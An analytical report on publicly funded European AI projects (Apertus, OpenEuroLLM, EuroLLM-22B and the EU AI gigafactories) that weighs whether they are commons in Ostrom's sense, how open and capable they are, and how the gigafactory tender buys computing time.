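# Publicly funded open AI models in Europe and the "CERN for AI" proposals: are they commons, and can they compete?

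## What would make a publicly funded AI system a commons

European governments have started to pay for artificial intelligence directly, largely because a few companies, most of them outside Europe, control the strongest systems and the computers that run them. Four projects stand out. Swiss public institutions built Apertus, a large language model (an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text), and published it for anyone to download. OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded project to build open language models for Europe's languages. The AI gigafactories are very large computing centres that the EU plans to back, though it had selected none by December 2026. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a non-profit research lab that seven EU states launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It was partly a response to years of calls for a "CERN for AI", an institution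 where states would pool money, computers and researchers as they do at the physics laboratory near Geneva.

Whether each of the four can compete with companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind depends on its money, chips and results. Deciding whether any of them is a commons first requires a definition, because people often use the word loosely to mean little more than "free to download".

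### Public goods and commons

The classic worry about shared resources comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. Each herdsman gains the whole value of an extra animal but bears only a small part of the damage, so they all keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin saw two remedies, private ownership and government control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged this with fieldwork in *Governing the Commons* (1990), describing irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures that had lasted, some for centuries, under rules made by their own users. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that Hardin mistook open access, in which a resource has no rules at all, for a commons.

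Ostrom found eight features that the lasting institutions tended to share. They had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules, and outside authorities respected the users' right to do so. They also had monitoring, penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Larger systems had several layers of organisation, one inside another. Hess and Ostrom (2007) repeat the list in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, but warn that it came from small, homogeneous systems and that nobody had yet established whether it holds for large and complex ones. The list is therefore more useful as a starting point than as a checklist.

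Hess and Ostrom also sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and it is excludable if an owner can easily keep people out.

| | Non-rival | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets | Common-pool resources: libraries, irrigation systems |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Private goods: personal computers, doughnuts |

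A published AI model is a public good, because nobody can recall the copies in circulation and making another leaves no less for anyone else. Time on an AI chip is a private good, because the owner can refuse access and the time one user takes is unavailable to others. So neither of the main things that European governments are buying is a common-pool resource by nature, and either could become a commons only through rules and institutions.

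Copying a dataset does not wear it out, but someone has to document it, correct it, host it and defend its licence, and that labour is scarce. Anyone can use a public good, but a commons also has a community that makes the rules and does the upkeep. An essay in The Wealth of the Commons points out that private rights holders or the state can also manage a shared body of knowledge, in which case it is shared without being a commons. Hess and Ostrom insist that a commons can turn out well or badly, so they do not use the word as praise.

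All this boils down to three questions to put to any publicly funded AI project:

1. What do people share, and is it rival?
2. Who may use it, and on what terms?
3. Who makes the rules, and who pays for upkeep?

### A file and an hour

The EU paid for EuroLLM-22B, a multilingual model that is separate from the OpenEuroLLM project. It has 22 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 44 gigabytes. A university in Porto and a hospital in Tartu can both download it, and neither gets a worse copy because the other has one. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets both adapt the model and build products on it. But downloading it neither gives them a say over the next version nor obliges them to help pay for one.

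Machine time, by contrast, is allocated by application. The EU and participating states buy supercomputers through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC, and computing centres around Europe host and operate them. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, it manages 35 to 50 per cent of a machine's time, depending on the class of machine, and gives that time free to researchers, public bodies and companies that apply successfully. Some of the machines are now the core of "AI Factories", which add support staff and services for people who train AI models.

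Computing time is free but limited. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a small company or start-up can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. That is about 23 chips running day and night, which nobody else can use during that time. Bigger requests go through a separate track with cut-off dates. In EuroHPC JU's scheme for scientists, experts review every proposal, and successful applicants get access for six months.

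A model file is non-rival, open to everyone, and controlled by its developers. An hour of supercomputer time is rival, and public bodies ration it among applicants who meet their criteria. Users of the machines have light obligations in return: they acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help at events that spread the results, and file a report. Garrido-Merchán finds that EuroHPC has one of Ostrom's eight features, layered organisation, because national centres are part of a European body, but that it falls short on self-government by users, which Ostrom considered especially important.

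### Degrees of openness

AI models range from closed to fully open, depending on who may use them and on what terms. At the closed end, a company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, so people can use it only through an interface. Some developers share the weights with approved parties under contract. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its code, its documentation, and either the training data or the means to rebuild that data.

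There is disagreement about where "open source" begins on this range. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it, all without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

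How much developers must disclose about training data is disputed. The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require them to release all the raw data. They must provide enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including a list of the public data and where to find it, and a description of any data that nobody can lawfully share. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (a German foundation) and the think tank Open Future, calls for the datasets themselves to be released under open licences. In May 2025 it found that very few state-of-the-art models met this standard, and gave as an example OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Requiring every dataset would exclude models trained on medical records, for example, while accepting descriptions leaves outsiders unable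 to check what data was used. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the EU stop waiting for agreement, treat the Open Source Initiative's definition as the minimum for funding, and reward projects that go further.

Other researchers have given up on a single line. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who founded the European Open Source AI Index at Radboud University in the Netherlands, compare openness to press freedom: it comes in degrees and it has several parts, so anyone who hears that a model is open should want to know how open, and in what respect. In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index scored models on twelve criteria in three groups:

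- **Availability:** the data and the weights, each for both the base model and the finished version that users meet, plus the training code.
- **Documentation:** explanations of the code and of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a short account of what the model is for and where it fails) and a datasheet (the same for the data).
- **Access:** the licences.

The weights for both the base and finished versions of EuroLLM-22B, for example, are online under an open licence, as are the data its developers used to teach the finished version to follow instructions. For the much larger body of text used to train the base model, the technical report only describes the datasets and gives their versions. The European Open Source AI Index also records no peer-reviewed paper or datasheet for the model. EuroLLM-22B is still much more open than Meta's Llama models. Meta markets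 Llama as open source, but Dingemanse and Liesenfeld find very little open about it except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) note in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that the EU's AI Act regulates open source systems differently from others. This gives companies a reason to call their systems open source when they aren't, a practice known as open-washing.

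The Index can't establish whether a model is a commons, though, because its twelve criteria all concern what a developer publishes, not who decides what the next model will be like or who pays for it. A model could get full marks and still be open access in Ostrom's sense rather than a commons.

### The case for public AI

Sieker and colleagues start their case for government funding with cost. Training a leading model and serving it to users takes so many chips that only a few companies can do both on their own. Everyone else rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose data centres depend heavily on Nvidia chips. The white paper cites an estimate that those three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and that the start-ups then spent most of the capital they raised on computing from the same three.

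In the white paper, Sieker and colleagues argue that if a handful of firms decide what to build, AI will follow those firms' incentives, and needs that bring in little profit will go unmet. They add that an alternative becomes more expensive the longer governments wait. They want public money for open models, computing power and skilled people, so that there is always at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones. They would have the state coordinate universities, companies and non-profits towards public ends, but not own everything from the chip to the chatbot, which they regard as close to impossible. In a follow-up from January 2026, *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker urge the EU to build computing capacity that supports open source AI.

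One framework has three criteria for judging a project: whether people can access it (public attributes), whether it serves public goals (public functions), and whether the public governs, funds or produces it (public control). These criteria are the basis for six levels. PyTorch, a free software library that came out of Meta, is on the lowest level, and public supercomputers such as the AI Factories are on the third. OLMo is on the fifth because it is fully open but relied on commercial computing. The top level is for systems like Spain's Alia, which combines public data, models and computing.

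The evidence for concentration is strong, but the case it makes for governments building AI is weaker, because regulators could also act on the companies directly. A Vanderbilt University proposal discussed in the white paper would have them do this alongside public building. The ladder also measures how public a project is, not whether it is a commons. A ministry could fund, own and run an excellent open model and reach the top rung without ever consulting its users. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, raises a related worry in its own proposal for public AI. It warns against depending too much on governments and wants a system in which neither they nor the big technology companies can decide AI's future alone. Sieker and colleagues answer that Mozilla offers no concrete way to escape existing dependencies, which seems fair but does little to resolve the worry.

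### Is open release enough?

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West raised a harder objection in *Nature* in 2024. As Garrido-Merchán reports it, they argue that many supposedly open AI systems are closed in substance, and that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. Suppose a start-up downloads a model's published weights for free. It then rents chips from one of the three big cloud companies to run the model, and has to reach customers through platforms that other large companies own. The start-up has a model it could not have made itself, but it can do little with it unless it pays the firms it hoped to do without.

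Giving a model away can even strengthen those firms. Sieker and colleagues describe an old business strategy of holding a monopoly in one layer of a technology while encouraging low-priced competition in the layers around it. A company that sells computing power benefits from free models.

Advocates of public AI mostly accept this diagnosis and use it to argue for going further. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls weights "inert" on their own, because without chips to run them, tools to adapt them and an interface that ordinary people can use, they benefit only a small, well-funded elite. Copies are also spread across many separate operators, so the records of what users ask and which answers they prefer are never pooled to improve the next model. Advocates therefore want public institutions to provide computing, so that people can train and run models without renting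 from the big cloud companies, and hosting, so that everyone else has somewhere to use them.

In principle, this answers the objection because it addresses computing and distribution, which the objection says open release leaves untouched. There is a precedent for publicly supported training. In 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model it had trained on a national supercomputer with publicly granted time. Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM highly on both collective decision-making and openness, which makes it one of the large models closest to a commons.

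The hosting half is much less secure. Sieker and colleagues concede that public computing was tiny compared with commercial computing in 2025, that public supercomputers have to serve every branch of science, and that they were not available for running finished models for the public. New public centres would still need chips, and Nvidia dominates that market, so some of the dependence would shift to the chip supplier. A grant of computing time can end when training does, but somebody has to keep paying for the chips that run a public model for as long as people use it.

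## Two public open models: Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Swiss public institutions have trained a large open model, Apertus, and found ways to keep it running for the public. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on CSCS's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The EU's project, OpenEuroLLM, started in early 2025 and published its first official model in December 2026.

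### How the Swiss team trained Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 AI chips at once. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) cites estimates that the usual non-English share is nearer 10 per cent.

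Website owners can turn away crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, through a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these refusals normally check the file only when they collect a page, so if a newspaper started refusing in 2023, articles collected before then stay in the training data. The Apertus team applied refusals retroactively. They took the million English-language sites that contributed the most text and the top million in other languages, and fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. They then deleted whatever the site now blocked from all the data collected between 2013 and 2024, which removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. If they could not get a site's file, they treated its text as usable. The method honours refusals much better than the usual practice, but it still uses text from owners who have not refused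 and have not given permission either.

The team also changed the training itself to stop the models from reproducing training text word for word, which would create copyright and privacy problems. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely. The error it reduces is normally the average of −log P(token | the tokens before it) over every token. A method called Goldfish loss excludes about one token in fifty from this average. The 50 tokens before each position determine whether it is excluded, so the same tokens are excluded in every copy of a repeated passage, and the model isn't trained to predict them there. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it is likely to depart from the original at one of these tokens. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data,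 some once and some up to 128 times. The method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions.

The Apertus team published the weights, code, snapshots from different stages of training and scripts for rebuilding the data. The European Open Source AI Index found the datasheets for Apertus 1.0 well documented.

### How much computing it took

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at six operations per parameter per token: two to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For the larger Apertus model that gives:

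6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. Apertus used a little under two-thirds of that amount. Outsiders cannot calculate the training compute of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same way, because these companies do not publish the models' parameter and token counts. But the EU adopted the threshold in 2024 to identify the most advanced models of the time, so Apertus was already small by frontier standards when it came out.

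In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the Apertus team's training recipe needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same error. However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate (the size of each correction) too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, and explain that the tight schedule kept them from testing more values at full scale. They also tried a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic late in training, but the error jumped and they had to switch back.

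### From "unusable" to version 1.5

Within weeks of Apertus's launch, Ibrahim recounts, some users were calling it "unusable" and complaining that it could not answer the most basic questions. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, replies that the model is a foundation for others to adapt and that the team never designed it to rival ChatGPT.

On 24 July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which used feedback from users to update the first models. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and CSCS (2026) also reports better reasoning, instruction following and use of external tools. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the team trained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion more. By the same rule of thumb, that brings the larger model to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the EU's threshold. Both models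 can now process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and users can turn on a mode in which the model reasons before answering. Ibrahim says version 2.0 is planned for 2027.

In its first year Apertus passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloads are a poor guide to use. Lavrovsky also knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred versions adapted by others, which are probably better evidence. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal papers at its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it in the newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it, and AI Singapore adapted it for South-East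 Asian languages.

Other users are less convinced. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers and flagged missing information more readily, but still trailed commercial models on Liip's top priority, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026. Some of the errors came from the software around the model. In one case, the search system fetched an outdated source on Zurich's population, which a better model would not have fixed.

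The Public AI Inference Utility hosts Apertus, so people can use it without chips of their own. Anyone can chat with the smaller 1.5 model there without an account, and developers can connect their own software. CSCS is launching a separate service for Swiss academics. Advocates of public AI say weights alone cannot provide this kind of public access.

### OpenEuroLLM and its first model

OpenEuroLLM has a budget of €37.4 million. Most of it comes from grants, as Sedlák reports in *Evropa má vlastní AI model*. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project's 20 partners, which include universities, companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, and supercomputing centres. They want to build fully open models for all the official EU languages and about a dozen others.

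OpenEuroLLM spent most of its first year on groundwork. *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists a shared catalogue of training data, a large synthetic dataset for languages with little text online, and small test models to work out how much of each language to include. With other groups, the project also built MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively licensed text that matched or beat strong datasets built without licensing limits.

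OpenEuroLLM's main constraint was computing power. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers, enough to run about a thousand GPUs for over a year. Yet in March 2026 Hajič still named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a major challenge. By May the project had put 20 models and 22 datasets on Hugging Face, many of them experiments.

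The first official model, Prelude 9B, came out on 3 December 2026. It has 9 billion parameters, and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes it as a base model that continues a text, cannot hold a conversation and has had no safety training. The consortium expected to publish a version that follows instructions within weeks, and was still preparing the data from the last phase of training for release. It had also just begun training a 32-billion-parameter model.

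Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, reviewed the consortium's own German results. On average, Prelude scored higher than the other fully open models of about its size, including the smaller Apertus, and clearly lower than Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Across several languages, it roughly tied with Qwen. These are respectable results for a first model, although the consortium had not specifically checked whether the German test questions also appeared in the training data. Prelude's design closely follows that of an earlier Qwen model, so the European developers have learned from Alibaba's published work.

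### What the scores show

A separate team, led from Lisbon, built EuroLLM-22B with money from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme and computing time from EuroHPC. The team trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, covering the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Unlike Prelude, EuroLLM-22B already has a version that follows instructions, and the paper *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares that version with Apertus 1.0 and several other models. Higher scores are better.

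| Model | Maths (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Knowledge, EU languages (MMMLU) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) | Translation, EU languages (WMT25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, fully open | 42.3 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B, fully open | 54.5 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, fully open | 85.7 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B, open-weight | 81.5 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
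| Llama 3.3 70B, open-weight | 74.6 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, open-weight | 88.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B, open-weight | 85.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 75.9 |

The EuroLLM team ran these tests itself, used other AI models to mark the answers, and classed its own model as fully open. Even so, the differences are too large to put down to bias. Llama has as many parameters as Apertus and beats it by 32 points in maths and 27 in coding. It also scores higher on knowledge in the EU's languages. The two European public models are good at translation, where EuroLLM-22B is about level with Google's Gemma. Apertus does very well on one translation test but badly on the other.

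Openness may explain some of this, but publishing everything can't be the main problem. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who chose Apertus because it is fully open, told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to do without some data and is less capable as a result. But OLMo is also fully open, and it scores about twice as high as Apertus in maths and coding. The stricter rules on which data Apertus could use may have weakened it somewhat.

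The last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, looks like a better explanation for at least part of the gap. The base version of Apertus 70B is stronger than that of EuroLLM-22B, yet the finished EuroLLM-22B often beats the finished Apertus. If the last stage is the cause, the Apertus team can fix some of the weakness without training a new model from scratch. Version 1.5 follows instructions better, which is consistent with this explanation.

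The table includes no frontier models, so the gap to the best commercial systems is larger than these scores suggest. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus and likes it for translation, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. His colleague Damiano Binaghi says version 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Neither Apertus nor anything from OpenEuroLLM competes with the frontier labs on general ability, and Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss team, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

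### Whose models are they?

The files the Swiss team shares are non-rival, but producing them takes computing time that other projects then can't use. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people argue about how those resources are divided.

Anyone may use Apertus, including for profit, under the Apache 2.0 licence. But users must accept a usage policy and share their email address and username before they can download the version 1.5 weights from Hugging Face, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

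Apertus falls short of a commons in its rules. Three researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project, and public institutions supply the machines and most of the upkeep. Users' feedback shaped version 1.5, but users have no vote. A canton that relies on Apertus for its translations can keep and adapt its copy, but it has no formal say over what version 2.0 will be good at.

OpenEuroLLM also releases its results to everyone under Apache 2.0, and it has something closer to a community behind them. Its partners curate the catalogue of training data together and keep shared copies on several supercomputers, so that each group doesn't have to collect and store the same text. That looks a lot like a knowledge commons, but its only members are the organisations in the consortium. OpenEuroLLM promises "community involvement" and an active community of developers, but these are goals and don't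 yet give anyone outside the consortium a right to make decisions. The funding is a project grant, so someone will have to find another way to pay for the catalogue's upkeep when the grant runs out.

### Is it worth building them?

Cyron and Jitsev, two researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Association, want Europe to aim much higher. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, they point out that developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights, and that governments can also intervene. If the next generation stayed closed to Europe, it would be stuck with the old one, and nobody has shown that an older model can be adapted to match a newer one. They also argue that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and methods, which are very hard to reconstruct from the weights. Europe will need to assess the models that its economy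 and public administration rely on, and they think only people who have built such models can do that properly. Finally, they argue that those who build frontier models see new opportunities first.

The worry about losing access to the newest models is reasonable, but Apertus does little to address it. By Cyron and Jitsev's own reasoning, a model two years behind would not make up for that loss, though Switzerland would still have a team that knows how to train a large model. Apertus better supports the argument about risk, because outsiders can study exactly how the team made it, although nobody knows how far the findings apply to much larger systems.

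Business leaders disagree about whether Europe should try to build competitive frontier models, and the three cited here each recommend the business they are already in. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, reports that Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and would rather build applications on models that Europe buys. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, calls that a fundamental mistake. In Constantin (2026), *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, Mensch warns that Europe would get the "leftovers", and the head of the translation company DeepL agrees that Europe needs its own models.

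Other critics accept the goal but argue that a consortium that spreads a modest budget over many members can't keep up. OpenEuroLLM offers some support for this view. Its €37.4 million budget comes to less than €1.9 million per partner, and the project took nearly two years to publish a 9-billion-parameter base model. Hajič has called building such a model in the public sector and within a large consortium "a challenging task".

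But merging the projects would not solve this. By the rule of thumb used above, Prelude and EuroLLM-22B each took roughly 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of what Apertus took. All three together took about 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is still under the AI Act's threshold. Splitting the work three ways surely wasted some effort, but the larger problem is that the projects had too little computing in total.

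Supporters of these projects reply that they aim to cover Europe's languages, let outsiders inspect the models and respect the law, not to compete in that race. The claim about inspection is well supported. AI Singapore and Bajour both chose Apertus because they could see what went into it, which isn't possible with Llama or Qwen. On legal compliance, the Swiss team went further than most developers by removing text from sites that had later opted out.

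Language coverage is a weaker argument for the European models than it sounds. Apertus's training data includes Romansh and hundreds of other small languages, and the European models translate well. But Qwen and Llama beat both Apertus and EuroLLM-22B on general knowledge in the EU's official languages, so a Latvian school that wants the best-informed answers in Latvian may be better off with an American or Chinese model. English, mathematics and code also make up 80 per cent of Prelude's training data, which leaves a fifth for all other languages.

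## The AI gigafactories: public money for shared computing power

Europe's public model builders are short of computing power, and the AI gigafactories are the EU's main plan for supplying more. Private consortia would build, own and run these data centres, each several times larger than any machine in the EuroHPC network. The EU and national governments would buy part of the computing time in advance.

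### From announcement to tender

The European Commission launched InvestAI on 11 February 2025 with the aim of raising €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission launched InvestAI Initiative to finance AI gigafactories*. Of this, €20 billion was intended for gigafactories, starting with four sites that would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission says an informal call for interest then drew 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 countries.

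The planned form of public support changed from grants for equipment to commitments to buy computing time. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave EuroHPC JU the legal power to support gigafactories. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, the regulation let public bodies either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The call for tenders of 30 July 2026 uses only the second method.

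The call covers up to seven sites in two lots:

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

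Participating states must at least match the EU's money, which would bring the public total to about €10 billion if everything goes ahead. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected additional private investment at more than €20 billion.

EuroHPC counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, so a gigafactory with newer chips needs far fewer than the headline number. The conversion table in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) counts one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system as 7.26 H100s. A consortium could therefore reach "100,000 chips" with about 13,800 of the newer ones, though bidders for large sites earn extra points for going up to 200,000 units.

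The original deadline for all bids was 12 November 2026. In October, when no bids had come in, EuroHPC moved it to 3 December, as reported in Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for Lot 2. The delay was meant to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit money, because a bid isn't eligible without a formal commitment from the host country's government.

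EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but it set that target before the extensions, so the Lot 1 awards will probably come later. Agence Europe expects construction to begin in 2027. Each site must open within 18 months of its contract being signed, so some may not open until late 2028.

### How the public buys computing time

A consortium of companies that wants to build a large site finds land and electricity, chooses its chips and offers EuroHPC an hourly price per chip. The site must be in the EU, and the consortium's lead member, the coordinator, must be under EU control. Other members can come from outside the EU, including from any OECD country. Independent experts assess the bid, and EuroHPC's governing board decides.

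If its bid wins, the consortium builds the site and pays for the construction, electricity and staff. Public payments start only when the site has passed a technical audit and opened, and they continue for five years. In return, the EU and the participating states get a guaranteed share of the computing time. The consortium sells the remaining hours. If the next EU budget provides the money, new contracts will then cover computing time on an enlarged site.

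The EU pays at most 17 per cent of a consortium's spending on computing equipment. A consortium therefore has to spend about €1.2 billion on equipment to receive the full €200 million in the opening phase. With a matching national contribution, public money covers about a third of the equipment cost.

EuroHPC ranks the bids with this formula, in which each part has a maximum of 100 points:

Total = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

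EuroHPC bases the price score on the cost of a chip-hour divided by the chip's performance, so a faster chip can score better even if it costs more.

How much time the public gets depends on that price. One example in the tender uses €2.50 per chip-hour for a managed platform on which developers train and run models, and €3.50 for ready-made AI services. The initial mix at large sites is 60 per cent platform and 40 per cent services, which gives an average of €2.90. If an H100 cost that much, €400 million of EU and national money would buy about 138 million hours, equivalent to 3,150 chips running day and night for five years, or about 8 per cent of a 40,000-chip site. The prices are illustrative, and halving them would double the share. Even 8 per cent would be more than ten times the computing time that OpenEuroLLM won in 2025.

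When a site expands, EuroHPC adjusts the price per unit of performance:

New price = 0.8 × old price × change in producer prices × change in chip rental prices + 0.2 × old price

If producer prices rise by 10 per cent and chip rentals fall by 40 per cent, the public price falls by about 27 per cent. Public buyers thus get most of the benefit when computing becomes cheaper, but a fifth of their price is fixed.

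### Who gets the hours

Each government decides how to "manage, allocate and use" the computing time it buys, according to answers EuroHPC JU published before the call. EuroHPC JU also said that countries without a site could buy time. Under the tender, the managed platform is meant for researchers and AI developers, and the ready-made services are meant for public administrations and small companies. Governments can also return spare hours to EuroHPC JU, which would use them mainly for start-ups and small companies.

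Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, which owning computing hours does not guarantee. Public jobs share the machine with those of commercial customers, and if a government needs one large block of chips, the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". A public project on the scale of Apertus could therefore have enough hours and still have to wait for the chips.

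The consortium can sell the rest to customers around the world, including the big American cloud companies. These "anchor customers" may run their own services on the chips they rent, and the tender exempts those services from its general conditions on sovereignty. The tender still requires the site to screen all end users, including the cloud companies' customers.

Neither the minimum requirements nor the award criteria oblige anyone to publish a model trained at a gigafactory. EuroHPC wants the software that runs each site to be under European control within four years of opening, and open source as far as possible. For models, however, the tender's stated aim is to assure companies that their proprietary models will stay under their exclusive control. Governments could still make open release a condition for the computing hours they give away.

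A gigafactory is therefore a private facility with a large public customer, and not a commons. Computing time used by one person is unavailable to others, so it has to be allocated, partly by the market and partly by governments. A public governance body monitors who uses the machines and must approve major changes to a site's ownership or purpose. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary outline from June, limits membership of this body to the European Commission and the governments that provide the money, so users have no seats. The purchase also gives the public no ownership, so the consortium keeps the site when the contracts run out. A government could create something like a commons within its own share by letting the universities and small companies that use the hours write the rules for dividing them.

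### Ten billion euros against company budgets

Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. At that rate, it would spend as much in about two months as the €30 billion in public and private money planned for the whole gigafactory programme. The EU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so Alphabet's budget for the year would pay for roughly forty at that price.

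This shows that the programme can't give Europe as much computing power as even one of the largest American companies has, but Europe may still be able to train a strong model. Alphabet's spending also supports search, YouTube and a global cloud business, while the gigafactory budget doesn't include what European companies spend on other data centres.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a project with sole use of a full-size site's 100,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly 50 times what the larger Apertus 1.5 model took. With the 3,150 chips from the price example, a public project would manage about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the same time, or one and a half times what that model took. The public share at opening would therefore probably be too small for a very ambitious European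 model, although the whole site would be big enough.

In September 2026 the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others published a strategy that goes much further, seeking 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity for Europe by 2030. At their minimum full size, the seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, which would meet that target only if the world total were no more than 4 million. Alphabet alone could buy nearly 4 million in a year if it spent its whole budget on sites like these, so the world total in 2030 will surely be far higher, and the gigafactories could supply only a small part of the target.

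### Is the money real?

When the call opened, only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The EU has a reasonable excuse, since its current budget ends in 2027 and it can't promise money from a budget that governments haven't agreed yet. States must also match the first €1 billion, and a guaranteed customer should make it easier for consortia to borrow. Still, bidders must submit binding plans for a full-size site even though €4 billion of the EU's share is only an estimate.

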